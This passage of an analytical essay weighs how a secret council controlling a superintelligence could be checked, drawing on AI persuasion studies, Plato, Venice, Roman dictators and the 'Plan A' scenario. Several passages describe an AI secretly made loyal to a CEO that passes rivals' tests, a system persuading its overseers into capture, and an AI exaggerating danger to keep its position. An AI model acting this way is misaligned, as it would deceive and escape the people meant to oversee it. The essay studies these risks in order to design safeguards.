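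*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how a single insider might capture a council. It is set in the same fictional company as *AI 2027*. Fearing that the government will push him aside, the chief executive secretly has the company's AI systems made loyal to him. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee, which removes his special access and makes decisions by vote. Its members believe they share control of the AI, but it works for him. When some of them consider taking more power for themselves, the AI talks them out of it. Suspicious rival companies insist on testing it, but by then it is capable enough to pass their tests. He ends up holding the real power, while the president only performs ceremonies.

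AI Futures Project members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI systems don't themselves take over, and higher if small groups count too. These are guesses, and the scenario requires several assumptions to hold at once. One company must have a large lead, and its leader must want power. Developers must also be able to give an AI the goals they intend, while nobody can reliably check what goals it has. The scenario's introduction notes some tension between those last two assumptions.

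People know how to watch insiders, which is a reason for optimism. AI Futures Project thinks a government that was worried enough could prevent them from taking over, and that doing so would be considerably easier than making sure AI systems have the right goals. But the stewards of a secret council would have to police each other, as the committee members in *AI 2027* do by reading the logs. This works against one ambitious steward, including one who slipped past the original screening, but not against five who agree to seize power together.

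The scenario's chief executive also takes a large risk, since he can't inspect the AI's goals any better than anyone else. From the outside, he couldn't tell an AI that serves him from one that is using him until it no longer needs him.

### How persuasive AI is today

A superintelligence could capture stewards who came to it every week for advice by persuading them, without bribes or threats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well current AI models and skilled humans change people's minds, using nearly 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The models were more persuasive than every group of humans tested.

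| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and done paid research. Training against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

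AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models lost their lead over the trained debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

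Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) got a much more reassuring result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, although a more sensitive scale showed a slight shift. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved support by 21 points.

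The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. Its brief remarks also had little effect, since people whose conversations gave it more openings were no more persuaded. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

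### Stewards who consult the system for years

The covert study is the best evidence for the view that stewards could resist the system. Hidden influence had little effect even on people who weren't looking for it, and stewards would be on their guard. But their situation is much closer to the open conversation, because they come to the system to discuss the questions on which it might try to influence them. It never has to wait for a chance to raise them. Unlike dissatisfied chatbot users, the stewards also have no other system of its kind to switch to. Velez and colleagues also point out that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes, but a secret council would have no such auditors.

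How long the effects last matters too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A steward who talked to the system once would mostly return to her old opinion. Nobody has tested what happens after many conversations, but a rough calculation shows why it matters. A fall from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months means that about 82.6 percent of the effect survives each month. If each conversation pushed her the same way with full force, yearly conversations would never move her much more than 14 points. Monthly ones would eventually move her by:

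12.9 / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points

The true figure would surely be lower, because arguments persuade less when repeated and nobody can move past the end of the scale. The effects might not accumulate at all. But stewards would talk to the system far more than once a month, and it would be far more capable than any in these studies.

Good advice can also change a steward's mind. Suppose she opposes a treaty on sharing river water, and the system shows her that the river will run dry without it. If she now supports the treaty, she may have learned something. She has been captured if she would have accepted any claim the system preferred, true or false. One way to check is to let her hear the best case against the treaty from somebody who hasn't been talking to the system. In a secret council, almost everyone she is allowed to discuss it with has heard the same arguments from the same source.

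In the experiments, limiting AI to short, slow answers removed its persuasive advantage over trained humans. A directing council could order the system to answer this way, but the stewards would lose some useful information, and a superintelligence might still be persuasive in fifty words. A council that is only kept informed could request such answers but not order them.

### Plato's ban on property and family

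Plato worried about capture in Book III of the *Republic*, where Socrates says that the worst thing a shepherd could do is raise dogs that attack the sheep. He relies mainly on a good education to keep the guardians from turning on the citizens, but he also regulates how they live. They may own nothing beyond what they need, and nobody may have a house or storeroom that others can't enter. They eat together like soldiers in a camp, and the other citizens provide just enough food for the year. Guardians may not even touch gold or silver, because if they had land and money of their own, they would become landlords and farmers, and the citizens' enemies instead of their allies.

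In Book V, Plato also abolishes the guardians' families. They share partners, and no parent knows which child is theirs. He hopes that people who call the same things "mine" will be glad and sorry about the same events, and will have no relatives to favour.

In selectorate theory's terms, the ban removes most of the private goods that could buy a guardian's support. A guardian who can't own an estate or leave it to her children has little reason to accept one as a bribe. Anthropic's rule that its trustees hold no financial stake in the company is a much milder version of the same idea.

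Aristotle criticises the scheme in Book II of the *Politics*, arguing that people take least care of what they share with the most others. If a thousand sons belonged equally to every citizen, all of them would be neglected, and it would be better to be somebody's actual cousin. He compares affection spread this widely to a little sweet wine in a lot of water. He also observes that people who own things in common quarrel more than those who don't, and he blames such conflicts on human wickedness, which abolishing property wouldn't cure. He thinks the guardians would be unhappy too. Plato had answered that the aim was the happiness of the whole city, but Aristotle doubts that a city can be happy if its parts are not.

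Aristotle made a more damaging point against another reformer, Phaleas, when he said that nobody becomes a tyrant to keep out the cold. People commit the greatest crimes in pursuit of honour and excess, so a ban on wealth removes only the smaller temptation. A steward with no money could still want her own ideas to govern the world, and the superintelligence would give her the means to impose them.

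Plato's rules would also be hard to enforce in secret. His guardians live in plain view of the citizens who feed them, and those citizens would soon notice a hoard of gold. Hidden stewards would need ordinary homes and jobs as cover, and only their colleagues would know what they were supposed to give up.

The ban on families would probably make capture by the system more likely. Stewards without partners or children would have fewer people to contradict them and more reason to turn to the system for company. A husband who knew nothing about the council might still notice that many of his wife's opinions had changed within a year, and ask her why.

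## Safeguards and what each leaves unsolved

Plato tried to prevent capture by controlling how his guardians lived, but a modern defender of the council would more likely change how it works. A legislature could grant the council its power and revoke it. Lotteries could fill its seats, or large panels of ordinary citizens could make some of its decisions. Several bodies could each hold part of its power, or that power could expire. Governments could also spread control of advanced AI more widely instead of creating a council.

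The table shows how far each design would answer the objections about authority, consent, selection, verification, succession and capture if it worked well. The last column shows what could remain secret.

| Safeguard | Authority | Consent | Selection | Verification | Succession | Capture | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public mandate that a legislature can revoke | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Weights, methods and current operations |
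| Lotteries and short terms, in secret | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Everything at first, but leaks become likely |
| Citizens' panels with real power | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Technical details |
| Divided power, in secret | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Nearly everything, though more people know it |
| Secret council with a fixed term | Partly, in an emergency | No | No | No | Mostly, if the term really ends | Partly | Everything until the term ends |
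| Control of AI spread widely | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Weights, and perhaps a third of new algorithms |

### Power that a legislature can take back

In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters can't remove. He thinks the need to keep a commitment is a better reason than expertise. A government that promises low inflation may be tempted to break its promise before an election, whereas central bankers don't need votes and want a reputation for doing their job well. Expertise isn't a sufficient reason, he argues, because experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide.

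A defender of the council could adapt this argument. A government might promise never to use a superintelligence against its opponents, and an independent council might keep that promise more reliably than politicians would.

But Tucker attaches strict conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. A democracy should insulate an agency from politics only after wide public debate, and only if:

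1. Legislators can specify its goal.
2. People's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost.
3. Governments have trouble committing themselves to the policy.
4. The agency's tools will probably work, and there are experts outside it.
5. It won't have to make big choices about values or who gets what, or shift political power.
6. The legislature can oversee the agency and judge whether its rules are working.
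7. Society can give its officials the kind of esteem that keeps them loyal to the goal.

The public hasn't debated a council it doesn't know about, legislators can't oversee it, and outside experts can't study its methods. Its stewards can't gain or lose public esteem, so they lack the motive that Tucker relies on to keep officials honest.

A publicly known council whose job is to steer humanity would still make the choices about values that Tucker reserves for elected politicians. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that many fields, such as environmental policy, lack the consensus that would justify insulating an agency. A narrow mandate to prevent engineered pandemics would come closer to that consensus, because hardly anyone wants more pandemics. But legislators would also need a goal they could monitor, and they would struggle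 to observe how many pandemics the council had prevented.

Tucker's rules for designing an agency would help with selection, succession and capture. No single politician could fill the committee with allies, terms would be long and staggered, and members would have equal votes. If politicians could override the agency, the law would have to say so, and they would have to disclose each override. But a legal override only works if somebody can stop the system. Tucker also notes that in the United States laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal, so a council there could outlast its public support.

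Tucker uses bank supervision as an example of excessive secrecy. Supervisors have insisted that they can't publish the condition of a bank, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. He wants politicians to decide how severe a shock the banking system should be able to survive, and supervisors to work towards that public standard. A legislature could similarly decide what a council may use its system for and how much risk it may take, without learning where the data centres are.

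Under such a mandate, the council could hide the weights, its security arrangements and any operation in progress. It would no longer be protected by rivals' ignorance of the system, and people would know that something was protecting them.

### Lotteries and short terms in Venice

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice used lotteries to make the election of its head of state, the doge, hard to manipulate. The Great Council, the city's main assembly, began by drawing thirty of its members by lot and then reducing them to nine by another draw.

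| Electors | Whom they chose | Approvals needed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 people | 7 | A draw reduced the 40 to 12 |
| 12 | 25 people | 9 | A draw reduced the 25 to 9 |
| 9 | 45 people | 7 | A draw reduced the 45 to 11 |
| 11 | 41 people | 9 | All 41 took part in the final vote |
| 41 | The doge | 25 | The doge took office |

A faction with 40 percent of Venice's Great Council had only about a 2.5 percent chance of getting at least seven of the first nine electors, enough to choose the next forty by itself. But it had about a 77 percent chance of getting at least three, enough to block people it disliked. The procedure therefore favoured candidates whom several factions could accept. It did nothing for people outside the Council, which became a hereditary body of nobles in the decades after 1297.

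Venice also had a council that worked in secret. The Great Council created the Council of Ten in 1310, after a failed revolt, and meant it to last about two months. It became permanent in 1335. Its members served one-year terms and could not serve two in a row, and its three heads changed every month. The Ten heard cases in private, used informers, and gradually took over much of the republic's diplomacy and finance. But everyone knew the Ten existed, and the Great Council elected them. In 1582 the Great Council refused to elect the additional members who usually sat with the Ten, and the Senate regained much of the power it had lost.

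A stewardship council could copy the short terms. Anyone trying to control it through bribery would have to keep bribing new stewards, and a bad steward would soon leave office. But former stewards would still know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year. With nine permanent stewards, the chance that the secret gets out within ten years would be about 60 percent. If nine new people took over every year, ninety people would know by the tenth year, and the chance would be over 99 percent.

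Short terms could also make the stewards more dependent on the system, because it would have a record of every earlier decision while they were still learning the job.

### Panels of ordinary citizens

Dahl wanted to use lotteries openly. In *Democracy and Its Critics*, he proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for about a year and then announce their conclusions. They could hold hearings, commission research and get advice from scholars and specialists. He expected their judgement to show what the public would think if it knew as much as they did. He wanted such panels to complement legislatures.

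A randomly chosen panel of a thousand people is much more representative than a panel of nine. If a minority makes up 10 percent of the population, a panel of nine has a 39 percent chance of including none of its members. With a thousand people, the chance is practically zero. The larger panel is also well suited to the questions that Dahl thought experts had no special right to settle, such as how much risk to accept.

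Companies and governments have tried similar methods on questions about AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2024 a Belgian panel of 60 randomly chosen people spent three weekends discussing AI and made recommendations to politicians. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic used an edited version of these principles to train a research model, and later used one clause to train a model it released. None of these groups could make a binding decision.

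Ovadya and colleagues rank such processes by how much power they have:

- Level 0: a company or government decides alone.
- Level 1: it asks citizens for advice when it wants to.
- Level 2: citizens write a rule that takes effect unless the company or government changes or vetoes it under a procedure fixed in advance.
- Level 3: their decision is binding.
- Level 4: certain events, such as a plan to release a new model, automatically start a binding process.
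- Level 5: democratic bodies also decide when and how these processes take place.

A council that consulted a citizens' panel only when it chose to could ignore the panel's answer or never ask about its most controversial plans. The panel would need level 4 to prevent both. But Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving a panel binding power before it is informed, representative and hard to manipulate. If the superintelligence wrote all the panel's briefings, a thousand people could all make the same mistake.

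A panel of a thousand people couldn't keep the system's existence secret. But they wouldn't need its weights or location to decide, for example, whether it may read private messages to prevent terrorist attacks. The council could keep the weights and location secret and carry out the panel's decision.

### Several councils, several keys

Another way to make a directing council safer is to prevent any single group from controlling the system. Engineers can split a cryptographic key among five people so that at least four must cooperate to use it. Suppose each person independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least four are corrupt, and can give an order by themselves, is about 0.05 percent, compared with 10 percent if one person held the whole key.

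However, any two people can now block a legitimate order, and the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 8 percent. It would therefore make sense to require fewer people to stop the system than to give it a new task.

Separate bodies could also divide the work, with one council approving orders, another reading the logs, and a third controlling the off switch. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that a board set firm limits on what AI systems may do in research, with stricter oversight as the systems speed up the research. Dividing these powers would achieve little for an informed council, because its members cannot give orders.

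Outside auditors could watch everyone involved, though current practice shows how hard this is. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its work on a public report about the risk that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta could lose control of their AI. METR had to show in advance why each question mattered, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. The employee's friend compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether the owner knew of any doors that might be unlocked.

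Even with better access, the checks could all fail together, as AI checkers can when they share errors. If three bodies review every order but all rely on the system to explain what the order will do, one convincing but wrong explanation can mislead all three.

Dividing the keys protects people from each other, but not from a system that none of them can evaluate. This is the shared weakness Rost identified.

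A divided council can keep nearly all its secrets, though more people will know them. It will also act more slowly, which could defeat its purpose if it exists to stop attacks that unfold within hours.

### A council that ends

A council justified only by an emergency could have a fixed term, as dictators did in the Roman Republic. In a crisis, one of the two consuls who led the state named a dictator for a particular task, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator held office for at most six months. The Senate and the other magistrates remained in place, and everybody knew who the dictator was and when the term would end.

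Rome's time limit on dictators worked well for a long time. But in 82 BC Sulla, who had just won a civil war, became dictator without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Sulla eventually resigned, and Caesar ruled until he was assassinated. By their time, the generals' armies mattered more than the legal limits on the office.

An older Roman story is closer to a stewardship council. According to Roman tradition, ten men replaced the consuls in 451 BC to write down the laws. A second board of ten took over the next year and refused to leave when its term ended. It gave up power only after soldiers and common people left the city in protest. Machiavelli thought the dictatorship had been safe because the other offices continued to operate, while nobody remained to restrain the ten.

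Nobody outside a secret council would know when its term was supposed to end. The stewards would have to dissolve it themselves, and they could easily persuade themselves that the emergency wasn't over. The superintelligence might be the best judge of the danger, but if it valued its position, it would have a reason to exaggerate. Under Tucker's principles, only the legislature, or elected leaders using powers it has given them, may extend an agency's powers in a disaster. A few legislators could do this in secret, but then the council would no longer be the only group that knew.

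A technical limit might be more reliable than a promise. The system's chips could be designed to stop unless a separate body regularly renewed their permission to run. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a version for countries, in which American and Chinese chips would each need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. The limit would work only if the system couldn't get around it and its users couldn't get other chips.

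Somebody would also have to decide what happens to the superintelligence after the council ends. If it keeps running without the stewards, humans lose a check on it. If it shuts down, the danger it was preventing may return. A legislature could take it over, but legislators who had only just learned of it would have little time to prepare.

A fixed term preserves all the security benefits of secrecy until it ends. It works much better for a race that will soon be over than for permanent dangers such as engineered viruses.

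### Spreading control instead: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments trace existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones and move them to data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor. The project thinks this would cover about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both countries then raise the permitted level of AI capability together, pausing in the mid-2030s at around the level of the best human experts so that AIs at that level can help solve the remaining safety problems.

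Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain that each country would regulate its own companies and the others could verify what they were doing, with no single world regulator.

The plan relies on what it calls total research transparency instead of trusted insiders. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, nearly all code, experiments and training methods would be public. Anyone could buy computing time and test unfinished models as company researchers do. The weights would stay hidden, even from the company researchers. If a company or government tried to train a secret loyalty into an AI, thousands of outsiders would have a chance to find it.

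This openness has a security cost, which the supplement estimates by comparing three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can check the research | Share of new algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors inside the data centres, with edited reports for outsiders | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send information out | About 14% |

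Algorithmic security is the closest of the three to a stewardship council, because outsiders have to trust the people inside. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would protect about 86 percent of new algorithms, compared with about 33 percent under total transparency. It describes these figures as very rough guesses by people who aren't security experts. The AI Futures Project accepts the weaker protection under total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects that use leaked algorithms.

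Protecting the weights would also be difficult. Data centres could be limited to sending out about one megabyte per second, and the public could see everything they sent. But that is still about 31 terabytes a year, so the limit would protect very large models much better than small ones.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* criticises the plan for detailing how countries would watch each other but not how they would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, can ban a training method they consider unsafe. The critique suggests this could mean "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that the plan would be an improvement even without one. But people in countries with little bargaining power would still be ruled by governments they can't remove.

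The critique also warns that governments could monitor most AI use, with full privacy guaranteed only for a small number of weaker AIs. Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI. A reader objected that whoever carries out such a plan could agree to keep the controls and drop the privacy guarantee. Transparency about research would help people notice this but wouldn't give them the power to prevent it.

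Tom Davidson of Forethought worries about what happens if the deal collapses. While it lasts, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an explosion of AI-driven research about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster (5²), so a process that would once have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster (5⁴), and the same process could take less than a day.

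The plan tries to prevent cheating by letting each country destroy the other's computers. American data centres could be in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. But a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, along with much of its economy. Davidson doubts that leaders would go through with it. He leans towards starting with limits on hardware and allowing slow progress in software, so that there would be less computing power to misuse if the deal failed.

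Others think the plan doesn't go far enough. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who would prefer to shut down the development of superintelligence. Soares expects humans working with AIs on safety to reach wrong answers and continue anyway. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's creators give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

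Plan A also ends with something close to a guardian. Around 2040 in the scenario, once experts are very confident that AIs have the right goals, governments hand an AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Human leaders still make policy, but the AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them for a leader attempting a coup. Unlike a hidden council, it would take power publicly, after people had had years to study it and object. But if nobody could remove it, Dahl's objection to alienated authority would still apply. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the scenario before its release, wanted a slower handover. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that the scenario's creators would prefer one too.
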